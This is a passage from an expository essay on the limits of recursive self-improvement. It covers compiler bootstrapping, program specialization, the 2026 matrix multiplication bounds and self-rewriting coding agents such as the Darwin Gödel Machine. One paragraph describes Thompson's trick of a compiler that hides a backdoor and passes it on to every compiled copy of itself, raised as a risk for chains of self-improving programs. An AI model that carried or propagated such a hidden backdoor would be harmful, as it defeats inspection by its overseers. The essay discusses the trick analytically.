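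The quality of outside feedback matters as well as its quantity. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's own evaluation of its work, and find that self-improvement has succeeded most where the feedback was strongest.

A system can also get computing power from outside. According to Yampolskiy, Hall later suggested that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to try to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. Yampolskiy would count designing a faster kind of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory, since that doesn't make the system any better at improving itself.

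## Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler that compiles itself is a practical example of a closed chain, in which a program produces a faster version of itself without new ideas from outside. Programmers have long built compilers this way, and the improvement normally stops after the second build.

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An interpreter instead works through the source code piece by piece every time the program runs. Compiled programs usually run about ten times as fast as interpreted ones, and sometimes a hundred times, according to *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993). An optimizing compiler also looks for machine code that does the same job in fewer steps. For example, it can calculate 60 × 60 × 24 once, during compilation,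 so the program doesn't have to.

### Three builds of GCC

A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code. Programmers call this bootstrapping. GCC, a free compiler for C and several other languages, builds itself three times by default, in an order that GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes:

1. The compiler already on the machine compiles GCC's new source code. The result is stage 1.
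2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, producing stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it again, producing stage 3.

Suppose the new version has better optimizations, which make programs run 1.5 times as fast as the old compiler's output. The builds might then look like this:

| Build | Compiled by | Time it needs to compile GCC | Code it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | 60 minutes | Fast |
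| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 40 minutes | Fast |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | 40 minutes | Fast |

Stage 1 includes all the new optimizations but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its machine code. Stage 2 is the first build to benefit from those optimizations itself. Stage 3 is bit-for-bit identical to stage 2.

Jones and colleagues prove that this must happen if the compilers are correct. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source code, so they give the same output for the same input, though at different speeds. Stage 1 compiles GCC's source code to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles the same code to produce stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 are identical, as is every later build.

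GCC's developers compare stages 2 and 3 as a test, because a difference probably means that stage 2 compiled GCC incorrectly. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* notes that the full process takes three times as long as a single build but gives some confidence that the compiler works. A stage 3 compiler that ran faster than the stage 2 compiler would normally be a sign of a bug.

GCC can gain a little more speed from a profile of its own execution. In a "profiled" bootstrap, one build records how often each part of the compiler runs, and the final build uses these counts to guide optimization. In experiments with version 3.3, this made GCC about 7% faster at compiling C programs. The counts depend on the source code and the training task, not on the compiler's speed, so a second round with the same task would produce the same counts and no further speedup.

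The proof also assumes that a compiler's output doesn't depend on how much time it has. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, considers a compiler that searches for optimizations until its time runs out. If it ran faster it would find more of them, so its third build could be better than its second. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The total gain then rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, but never passes 25%. Even if the gains didn't shrink, the compiler would stop improving once it had tried every optimization it could make.

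### Programs that specialize other programs

An ordinary compiler optimizes a program without access to the program's input. A partial evaluator, or specializer, takes a program and part of its input. It carries out the steps that depend only on that part and outputs a new program that does the rest.

Jones and colleagues give the example of a program that raises x to the power n. If n is 0, the answer is 1. If n is even, the program works out x^(n/2) and squares it, and if n is odd, it works out x^(n−1) and multiplies by x. With n = 5, it has to call itself with n = 4, 2, 1 and 0, testing n each time. Specializing the program to n = 5 leaves only

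x × (x²)²,

which takes three multiplications and no tests. Knowing x instead of n would hardly help, because n determines which steps the program takes.

The same method can produce compilers. Suppose a tiny language has two instructions, "add" and "times". Its interpreter takes a list of instructions and a number x. For each instruction, it reads the text, identifies the kind of instruction and does the arithmetic. Specializing the interpreter to the list "add 3, times 2" removes the reading and identifying, leaving (x + 3) × 2, so the specializer has compiled the list without anyone writing a compiler.

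This is the first of three steps known as the Futamura projections, after Yoshihiko Futamura, who described them in 1971. Each one uses the specializer, which Jones and colleagues call mix:

| Projection | Program to specialize | Known input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Interpreter | One source program | A compiled program |
| Second | mix | Interpreter | A compiler |
| Third | mix | mix | A compiler generator |

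In the second projection, mix specializes itself to the interpreter. The result can turn any list of "add" and "times" instructions into plain arithmetic, so it is a compiler for the tiny language. The third projection produces a program called cogen, which turns interpreters into compilers. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) explains that cogen isn't tied to one language, giving the example of a single compiler generator that makes a C compiler from a C interpreter and a Perl compiler from a Perl interpreter. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), researchers in Copenhagen were the first to run all three projections on a computer, in 1985.

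A fourth step adds nothing. For every program p, running cogen on p gives the same result as specializing mix to p:

cogen(p) = mix(mix, p).

If p is mix itself, the right-hand side is mix(mix, mix), which is cogen. So cogen, which generates program generators, outputs an exact copy of itself when given mix, the specializer that made it.

The steps before that point can save a lot of time. Jones and colleagues often found that running the generated program was about 10 times as fast as running mix again. For example, compiling a source program with a generated compiler took about a tenth of the time needed to specialize the interpreter to that program. With some specializers, though, self-application has brought little speedup or even a slowdown.

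### A constant factor at most

Specialization can make a program much faster, but standard methods give at most what Jones and colleagues call a linear speedup, meaning that for any fixed value of the known input, the speedup has a limit that doesn't depend on the rest of the input. The similarly named linear speedup theorem for Turing machines, by contrast, allows a speedup by any constant factor.

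The proof, which Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard published and Yuri Gurevich found independently, relies on the specializer finishing. If the specializer takes 1,000 steps, the original program can never take 1,000 steps in a row that depend only on the known input, because the specializer would have had to carry them all out. At least one step in every 1,000 must depend on the unknown input, and the specialized program still has to take that step. The specialized program is therefore at most 1,000 times as fast as the original, however large the unknown input is.

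The limit on the speedup can be different for each known input, which sometimes makes the gain look more impressive than it is. For example, one program searches a text of n characters for a pattern of m characters in time proportional to m × n. Specializing it to a pattern makes the time proportional to n, so the speedup is proportional to the pattern's length but is still a constant factor for any particular pattern. Measured gains are usually far below the theoretical limit. In one set of tests, a program that splits text into words and symbols became 1.7 times as fast, and an interpreter running a program that lists prime numbers became 6.8 times as fast.

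Jones and colleagues also describe a demanding test of a specializer. The specializer receives a program p and an interpreter written in the same language that it interprets, and its output should run at least as fast as p. Several specializers pass, and each time the output is p itself, apart from the names of variables and the order of the parts. They remove all the overhead that the interpreter added but don't make p any faster.

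The theorem covers a simple language in which every step takes the same time, and a specializer that only precomputes known values, follows known jumps and makes separate copies of code for different known values. It doesn't cover methods that discard unnecessary work, store earlier results or merge repeated calculations. Storing results, for instance, reduces the running time of the usual recursive Fibonacci program from exponential to linear.

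### Transformations that escape the limit

*The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) describes an infinite hierarchy of automatic optimizers, each built on the ones below. Level 1 is close to supercompilation, which is more powerful than partial evaluation but still gives only linear speedups unless it merges repeated expressions. Level 2 is distillation, which can give superlinear speedups.

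Hamilton's example is a program that reverses a list by reversing everything after the first item and then attaching the first item at the end. Attaching an item requires walking through the whole list built so far, so reversing 1,000 items takes 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 999 = 499,500 steps. A better program moves the items one at a time to the front of a new list, which takes 1,000 steps. The speedup is about 500-fold for 1,000 items and 500,000-fold for a million. Supercompilation cannot find the better program. Earlier methods could, but only if a person supplied a "eureka" step, such as a law about joining lists. Distillation finds it automatically by comparing whole patterns of recursion instead of single expressions.

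A level-k optimizer that doesn't merge repeated expressions can speed up a program by a factor that grows no faster than n^(k−1), which is n at level 2 and n² at level 3. The rule for building each level from the previous ones is fixed, so a computer could go on producing stronger optimizers forever. However, the higher levels are useful only for programs that waste enormous amounts of time. If a program takes n² steps and the task needs n, an optimizer at any level can speed it up by at most a factor of n. Hamilton found few improvements beyond level 2, because programmers rarely write anything that inefficient.

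Even level 2 takes a lot of computation. *The Long Way to Deforestation (Technical Report)* (2024) calls distillation "generally impractical" because it has to make many comparisons between complicated structures. Another approach is to expand a program's recursive calls in advance, but this covers only a fixed number of calls, and on larger inputs the gain falls back to a constant factor. *Runtime Repeated Recursion Unfolding in CHR* (2023) avoids this limit by expanding the calls while the program runs, when the size of the input is known. The method applies to one kind of recursion in a language called Constraint Handling Rules.

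### Chiang's argument

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a New Yorker essay from March 2021. He argues that bootstrapping is a real case of software improving itself but that the improvement is limited, and he expects the same of AI. According to the subtitle, quoted in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), the singularity "will probably never come."

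The argument is right about compilers. Yudkowsky, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, had made the same observation in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He compares a self-compiling compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. The investor would have to keep reinvesting the interest to get compound growth.

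Yudkowsky and Chiang disagree about how much this tells us about other programs. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, and it applies a fixed set of optimizations that people wrote. When it compiles itself, it changes its machine code but not its source code, so the next build applies the same optimizations. A system that invented a new optimization could add it to the source code, and the proof that stages 2 and 3 are identical would no longer apply. GCC keeps improving from one release to the next because its developers do this. If an AI system took over this work, as some systems that rewrite their own code are starting to do, the chain could continue past the second build.

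However, being able to change its own source code is not enough for a program to keep improving. Lenat's Eurisko had rules for suggesting new rules, which it could apply to themselves. It started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It still ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. One commenter on the post objected that insights run out too, and that neither people nor computers have a special ingredient that prevents this. Compilers don't search for new insights, so their results can't resolve this disagreement.

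In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix calls compilers a good analogy but thinks Chiang misreads it. The blogger worries about a trick that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in 1984. A compiler can contain a hidden backdoor that it inserts again whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, even though the source code shows no trace of it. All three stages of a bootstrap would then have the backdoor, and stages 2 and 3 would still match. This is a reason to worry about what a chain of programs might pass on, but it doesn't make the chain better at improving itself. The blogger also argues that a machine learning model can use as much computing power as anyone gives it, which counts more directly against Chiang.

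### Faster programs and better designers

Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a process builds on its own results by giving it a large windfall and seeing whether its growth speeds up. Stage 2 of GCC fails this test. On a processor 1,000 times as fast, it would produce stage 3 in a thousandth of the time, but stage 3 would be the same program.

Chip design is less clear-cut. Yudkowsky guessed that the time chips took to double in power would rise only from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and fall only to 17 if they received computers from 2018 ten years early. A commenter replied that engineers could not simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that they could link many old machines together at little extra cost, but admitted he did not know how much computing Intel's work required.

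If the engineers were instead software running on the chips they designed, like the AI systems in Chalmers's example of ever-quicker doublings, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. But they would have the same ideas, only sooner. Yudkowsky considers this speedup the less interesting part of the problem, because a better mind differs from a faster one. He points out that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a human does in 95.

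## Matrix multiplication: endless improvements towards a fixed limit

A compiler that compiles itself applies the same optimizations in every build, but matrix multiplication kept improving because people, and lately AI systems, kept finding new methods. A proof from November 2026 establishes how far these improvements can go.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product of two matrices by multiplying the entries in a row of the first by the matching entries in a column of the second and adding up the results. For two n-by-n matrices, this takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so a faster method would be valuable.

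### Seven products instead of eight

Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method needs eight products: ae, bg, af, bh, ce, dg, cf and dh. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven:

- p1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p2 = (c + d)e
- p3 = a(f − h)
- p4 = d(g − e)
- p5 = (a + b)h
- p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

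The top row of the answer is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 and p3 + p5, and the bottom row is p2 + p4 and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6. For example, p3 + p5 = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top-right entry.

The identity uses one fewer multiplication but 14 more additions. It is useful because it also works when the eight letters stand for blocks of numbers instead of single numbers, since the factor from the first matrix stays on the left in each product. A program can cut two large matrices into quarters, multiply the matrices using seven block products, and compute each of those products the same way. So a method for small matrices gives one for large matrices, as Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

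Every doubling of n multiplies the number of products by 7 instead of 8. At n = 1,024, after ten doublings, the count is 7^10, or about 282 million, compared with 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, for the schoolbook method. In general, the count is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

The additions matter at small sizes. If the recursion goes all the way down to single numbers, Strassen's method takes more operations than the schoolbook method at n = 512 and about 8% fewer at n = 1,024. Programmers do better by switching to the schoolbook method once the blocks are small.

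### Fifty-seven years of records

The fastest possible methods for multiplying two n-by-n matrices take a number of operations that grows as n^ω, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. This exponent, ω, is at least 2, because any method has to output n² entries. Mathematicians lowered the upper bound on ω by finding identities for larger blocks. If an identity multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products, applying it recursively gives an exponent of log_v r.

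The last column below shows n raised to the exponent, in billions, for n = 10,000. It ignores constant factors, so it shows only the effect of changing the exponent.

| Date | Exponent | Billions of products at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 170 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 12 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 3.2 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 3.06 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 1.08 |
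| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd set the 1990 record. For the next 36 years, nearly all progress came from increasingly elaborate analysis built on an identity of theirs, using Strassen's "laser method". One refinement, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the record exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286. Over those 36 years, the exponent fell by about 0.004.

Extrapolating from those gains would have given a limit near 2.37, but only for the method that produced them. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the Coppersmith–Winograd approach could never bring the exponent down to 2.3078. OpenAI's results of September and October 2026 went below 2.3078 by starting from polynomials, and in about a month reduced the exponent 28 times as much as work in the previous 36 years had.

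OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 using an abstract theory that compares tasks through numerical invariants. The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct any. Blum's theorem leaves a self-improving program in a similar position, where a faster program exists but there is no way to find it. Within weeks of OpenAI's proof, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, constructed explicit algorithms for matrix multiplication. OpenAI had stated the result for complex numbers, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave a version that holds in every number system where division works.

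### An eleventh product in the gap

Pass starts with a way to find several polynomial products using fewer multiplications than there are products. The aim is to find all ten products AP1, ..., AP10 with nine multiplications, where A and P1 to P10 are polynomials with three coefficients each.

1. Form nine new polynomials, P1 − zP2, P2 − zP3, and so on up to P9 − zP10. Each has four coefficients.
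2. Multiply each of them by A.
3. Multiply the results by 1, z, z², ..., z⁸ and add them up. Neighboring terms cancel, leaving AP1 − z⁹AP10.
4. AP1 has only five coefficients, for the powers 0 to 4, and z⁹AP10 begins at power 9. The two don't overlap, so AP1 can be read off directly.
5. Since step 2 gave AP1 − zAP2, knowing AP1 gives AP2, which gives AP3, and so on.

This saves nothing yet, because nine polynomials with four coefficients each have 36 coefficients in total, while the original ten had 30. But the sum in step 3 has a gap at the powers 5 to 8, and Pass, generalizing a construction of OpenAI's, uses this gap for part of an eleventh product. He takes another polynomial Q, multiplies its coefficients by a symbol ε that stands for a vanishingly small number, and adds one of them to each polynomial in step 1, in an existing position. The three middle coefficients of AQ then appear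 in the gap. The rest of AQ overlaps with the other products, but its contribution disappears when ε goes to zero. Nine multiplications now produce ten full products and part of an eleventh, with no further increase in length.

With c multiplications instead of nine, the number of outputs grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain. Pass then exchanges the roles of the two inputs and the output, so that the saving applies to all three dimensions of a matrix product, and arrives at a fixed identity like Strassen's for much larger blocks. With enough variables and enough repetitions, its exponent can be anything above

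(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The exponent is 2.367 for c = 10, already better than the record of August 2026. It is 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

### No identity is the best one

The exponent from Pass's formula improves as c grows but never reaches 9/4. Coppersmith and Winograd had proved in 1982 that something like this had to happen. They showed that any identity of Strassen's kind can be used to build another with a lower exponent. Roughly, after applying the identity to itself many times, one can compute an additional, independent product with almost no extra work. So no single identity attains ω, whatever the value of ω.

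Their theorem covers algorithms, such as Strassen's, that apply one fixed identity recursively. The identity must multiply weighted sums of entries from the first matrix by weighted sums of entries from the second, then add and subtract the products.

So matrix multiplication, a problem people care about, has an endless chain of improvements, and each algorithm is faster than the one before by more than any constant factor on large enough inputs. But the inputs must be very large. If the constant factors were equal, an algorithm with the exponent for c = 1,000 would be ten times as fast as one with the exponent for c = 100 only when n reached about 10^98.

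A single program can also beat every algorithm in the chain. It could use one identity for small matrices, a better one for larger matrices and so on, switching only when the matrices are large enough for the better identity to make up for its larger constant. On large enough inputs, this program is faster than any algorithm that uses a fixed identity. The 1982 theorem does not apply to it, because it has no fixed identity. Levin search, with the random test for checking products, achieves the same thing automatically.

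### Why the exponent can't go below 9/4

For decades, many researchers expected successive improvements to bring the exponent down to 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about "exponent two" depended on a sense of how the world should be. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident in it, and was skeptical only because he saw no strong argument for it.

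On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026), the result holds over every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the fractions or the complex numbers.

The lower bound relies on assigning each computational task a value so that no algorithm can turn a low-value task into a high-value one. For matrix multiplication, the two input matrices and the output correspond to three points in some space, and each of the three indices links two of these points. One index numbers the rows of the first matrix and of the output, another numbers the columns of the second matrix and of the output, and the third runs along the row of the first matrix and the column of the second that are being combined. Each index takes n values and adds log₂ n times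 the distance between the two points it links to the task's value.

A list of r separate products of numbers has only one index, which takes r values and links all three points. It costs log₂ r times the price of a single bit shared by all three. If r products are enough to multiply the matrices, the matrix task can't cost more than the list, so

(sum of the three distances) × log₂ n ≤ (price of a shared bit) × log₂ r.

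The number of products r must therefore be at least n^(D/v), where D is the sum of the distances and v is the value assigned to a shared bit.

The ratio of the summed distances to the value of a shared bit depends on the space. In ordinary flat space, Zhou's formula sets that value at half the perimeter of the triangle, so the ratio is always 2, which only confirms that the output has n² entries. The better choice is a tripod, with three arms of length 1 joined at the center and distances measured along the arms. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the distances add up to 6. The value of a shared bit is 8/3, so the ratio is 6 divided by 8/3, or 9/4.

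Showing that such values are consistent for every possible task is much harder. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The full argument takes up most of a 111-page paper and works by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would let certain networks be compressed repeatedly. These networks test whether the words in a list are all different, and a separate theorem shows that they can't become as small as the compression would make them.

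The paper's result applies to arithmetic circuits, meaning fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that give the right answer for all matrices of a given size. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit that multiplies n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even with unlimited additions and subtractions.

OpenAI also checked the value of ω in Lean. According to Maier, the Lean version counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one operation and proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. It doesn't allow division and doesn't include the bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each size. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, division can be removed from a circuit without raising it.

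The bound has consequences for other problems. For instance, *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) considers four three-dimensional tables of numbers, with n entries along each side, where every two tables share an index. Combining them into a single number takes at least about n^(27/8) operations, because a faster method would also multiply matrices faster than the bound allows.

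### What is left to gain at n = 10,000

For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. Since 10,000^(9/4) is 10^9, any circuit needs at least 5 × 10^8. No chain of improvements can reduce the schoolbook count by more than a factor of 2,000, whoever designs the algorithms.

The largest possible reduction is 2n^(3/4), so it depends on the size:

| n | Schoolbook multiplications | Lower bound | Largest possible reduction |
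|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^6 | 15,812 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 2.8 million | 356 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 500 million | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 63,000 |

The total speedup passes every number as n grows, but it is finite at each size.

The bound is probably far from tight for small matrices. At n = 2 it gives three multiplications, but Winograd proved in 1971 that the minimum is seven, the number Strassen's algorithm uses. For matrices smaller than about 600 by 600, Markus Bläser's older lower bound of about 2.5n² multiplications is stronger. Even at n = 10,000, the new bound is only twice Bläser's 2.5 × 10^8. The new theorem is important because n^(9/4) grows faster than any constant multiple of n².

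As with sorting, the limit depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a row is (3, 5) and a column is (2, 4), so the entry they produce is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Pack the row into one number, 5003, and the column into another, 2004. Then

5003 × 2004 = 10,026,012,

and the middle three digits, 026, are the answer. One multiplication has replaced two. With longer packed numbers, one multiplication per entry is enough for matrices of any size, which makes 10^8 for n = 10,000, fewer than the theorem's minimum. There is no contradiction, because reading digits out of the middle of a number is not an arithmetic operation that the circuits can use. There is no real gain either. Each packed number has 10,000 parts, and multiplying two such numbers takes far more work than multiplying two ordinary ones. The bigger alphabet in the linear speedup theorem works in the same way.

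The theorem also concerns circuits that work for all matrices. A program written for matrices whose entries are mostly zero can skip most of the work.

### Algorithms too large to use

None of the algorithms with exponents near 9/4 is useful in practice. The constants in front of n^(9/4) are so large that Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would save time only on inputs too large to exist on Earth.

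Constants this large come from the way the exponents improve. An identity for v-by-v blocks can't save anything on a matrix smaller than v by v. To get closer to 9/4, Pass needs a larger c, more variables and more repetitions, all of which make the blocks bigger.

An algorithm that took K × n^(9/4) multiplications would beat the schoolbook method only when n was above K^(4/3). If K were a million, which is modest for an algorithm of this type, n would have to exceed 100 million. At eight bytes per number, each matrix would take up 80 petabytes. For the algorithm to save multiplications at n = 10,000, K would have to be below 1,000.

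Programs that multiply matrices therefore mostly use the schoolbook method, arranged to suit the chip's memory, or occasionally a few rounds of Strassen's. The schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices. Since 10,000 can be halved evenly four times, four rounds of Strassen's method would cut this to about 5.9 × 10^11. Improvements to identities for small matrices are more likely to matter in practice. For example, in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method require.

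An AI system that found a much faster practical method for multiplying matrices would speed up its own computations, since they consist largely of matrix products. OpenAI's system found the best possible exponent, but this didn't make it faster. The theorem doesn't rule out a practical method that comes close to the limit, because it allows K to be as small as 1/2. But no one has found such a method, and no one knows how much of the factor of 2,000 at n = 10,000 is achievable.

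### The Fourier transform

In the same week, OpenAI found a matching limit for the discrete Fourier transform, which calculates how strong each frequency is in a set of N measurements, such as samples of a sound. Doing this directly takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

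For 60 years nobody improved on N log N for the discrete Fourier transform in general. The first improvements, in October 2026, were tiny. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's first result lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. In *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, Yao and Liu (2026) proved in Lean that the power can be as low as 1 − 0.0030201659, which would save about 0.9% on a million samples if the constant factors were equal. This power is 5.9 billionths lower than the previous certified value.

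OpenAI's November proof puts the true power of log N at 1/2. The transform takes N × (log N)^(1/2 + o(1)) linear gates, where a linear gate adds multiples of two earlier numbers and o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. No circuit of linear gates can have a lower power. For a million samples, the 1965 algorithm gained a factor of 50,000 over the direct method. The entire remaining improvement is about 4.5-fold, the square root of log₂ N, apart from constant factors and the o(1) term.

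### Do ordinary problems have endless speedups?

The common view is that only artificial problems have speedups like Blum's. Zwirn describes a way to show that a particular problem has no such speedup. If every program for it needs at least h(n) steps on inputs of size n, and one program takes at most a constant multiple of h(n), that program is asymptotically optimal. Merge sort meets this standard among sorting methods that compare items.

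Knowing ω does not rule out an endless chain of improvements in matrix multiplication. The lower bound is n^(9/4)/2, but the algorithms take about n^(9/4 + γ), where γ can be any positive number. A chain of programs could still improve from n^(9/4) × (log n)² to n^(9/4) × log n, then to n^(9/4) × log log n and so on, without contradicting anything OpenAI proved.

Universal search with the random test rules out large endless gains, but only for programs that may use random numbers. Without randomness, this argument fails. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) proves that, for real numbers, checking a product with certainty takes about as many arithmetic operations as computing it. The checks in a universal search could then take longer than the best program itself.

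Problems where nobody knows a quick way to check a "yes" are more promising candidates for endless speedup. One is confirming that a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true however its variables are set. Engineers face this problem when they want to show that two chip designs always give the same output. A single setting that makes the formula false shows that it is not a tautology, but showing that it is one takes a proof, and the length of the shortest proof depends on the rules for writing proofs.

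A proof system is optimal if a program can translate proofs from any other system into it in polynomial time, which means that no other system's proofs can be more than polynomially shorter. In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved that an optimal system exists exactly when some program for confirming tautologies is at most polynomially slower than any other correct program. One half of this follows from Levin's idea, since a program could search for proofs in an optimal system and check each one quickly. Nobody knows whether an optimal system exists.

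If there is no best program for confirming tautologies, then for every such program, another is faster by more than any polynomial on infinitely many tautologies. In 2011 Hunter Monroe showed that this endless speedup is equivalent to a time-limited version of Turing's halting theorem. He saw this as a sign that having no best program and having no program at all may be related.

A proof of the speedup would prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, one program would confirm every tautology in polynomial time, and no other program could be faster by more than a polynomial factor. The question is therefore at least as hard as P versus NP, and the common view of ordinary problems remains a guess in this case.

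Even if the speedup exists, a theorem prover would have trouble using it. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that if no optimal proof system exists, then no single theory has short proofs of every statement of the form "this consistent theory yields no contradiction in a proof of up to n symbols". A prover could keep gaining speed by adopting stronger axioms, but its current axioms couldn't justify the new ones. The same difficulty stops a Gödel machine from approving its successor.

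## AI agents that rewrite their own code

The AI systems that now rewrite their own code rely on tests instead of a Gödel machine's proofs. These systems are agents, programs that call a large language model repeatedly, carry out the actions it chooses and show it the results. Researchers call the program around the model the scaffold. It contains the model's instructions, its tools, such as a file editor, and the rules for when to retry or stop. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that can write code can also edit the scaffold that directs it. Most self-rewriting agents use some version of this loop:

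1. Pick an existing agent.
2. Have a language model read the agent's code, and usually a record of a task it failed, and propose a change.
3. Make the change, which produces a new agent.
4. Run the new agent on a set of tasks that a computer can score.
5. Keep the new agent if it does well enough, and start again.

An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its short "improver" program took another program and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the best one. Zelikman's team then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each version by the average performance of the programs it improved. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and rediscovered known search methods such as genetic algorithms, but it got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The team did not consider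 this full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changed.

Researchers mostly measured later systems by their performance on coding tasks instead. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one of these systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix reported problems in real Python projects.

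### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, including low-scoring ones. It ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

To choose a parent, the DGM gives each agent in the archive a weight that rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. An agent that scores 50% gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no working children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that scores 20% and has no working children gets 0.047, so it can still be chosen.

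OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change to its own code. The new agent tries 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it usually goes on to 50 more.

The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

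The archive helped because two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, produced agents that scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
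| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements in the new agents could not help with later edits and there was no recursive self-improvement. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Recursive self-improvement therefore accounts for at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

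The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000. Both ran for 80 iterations, so the comparison doesn't show what the cheaper version would have achieved with the same budget, although its gains had tapered off early.

### Did better agents make better edits?

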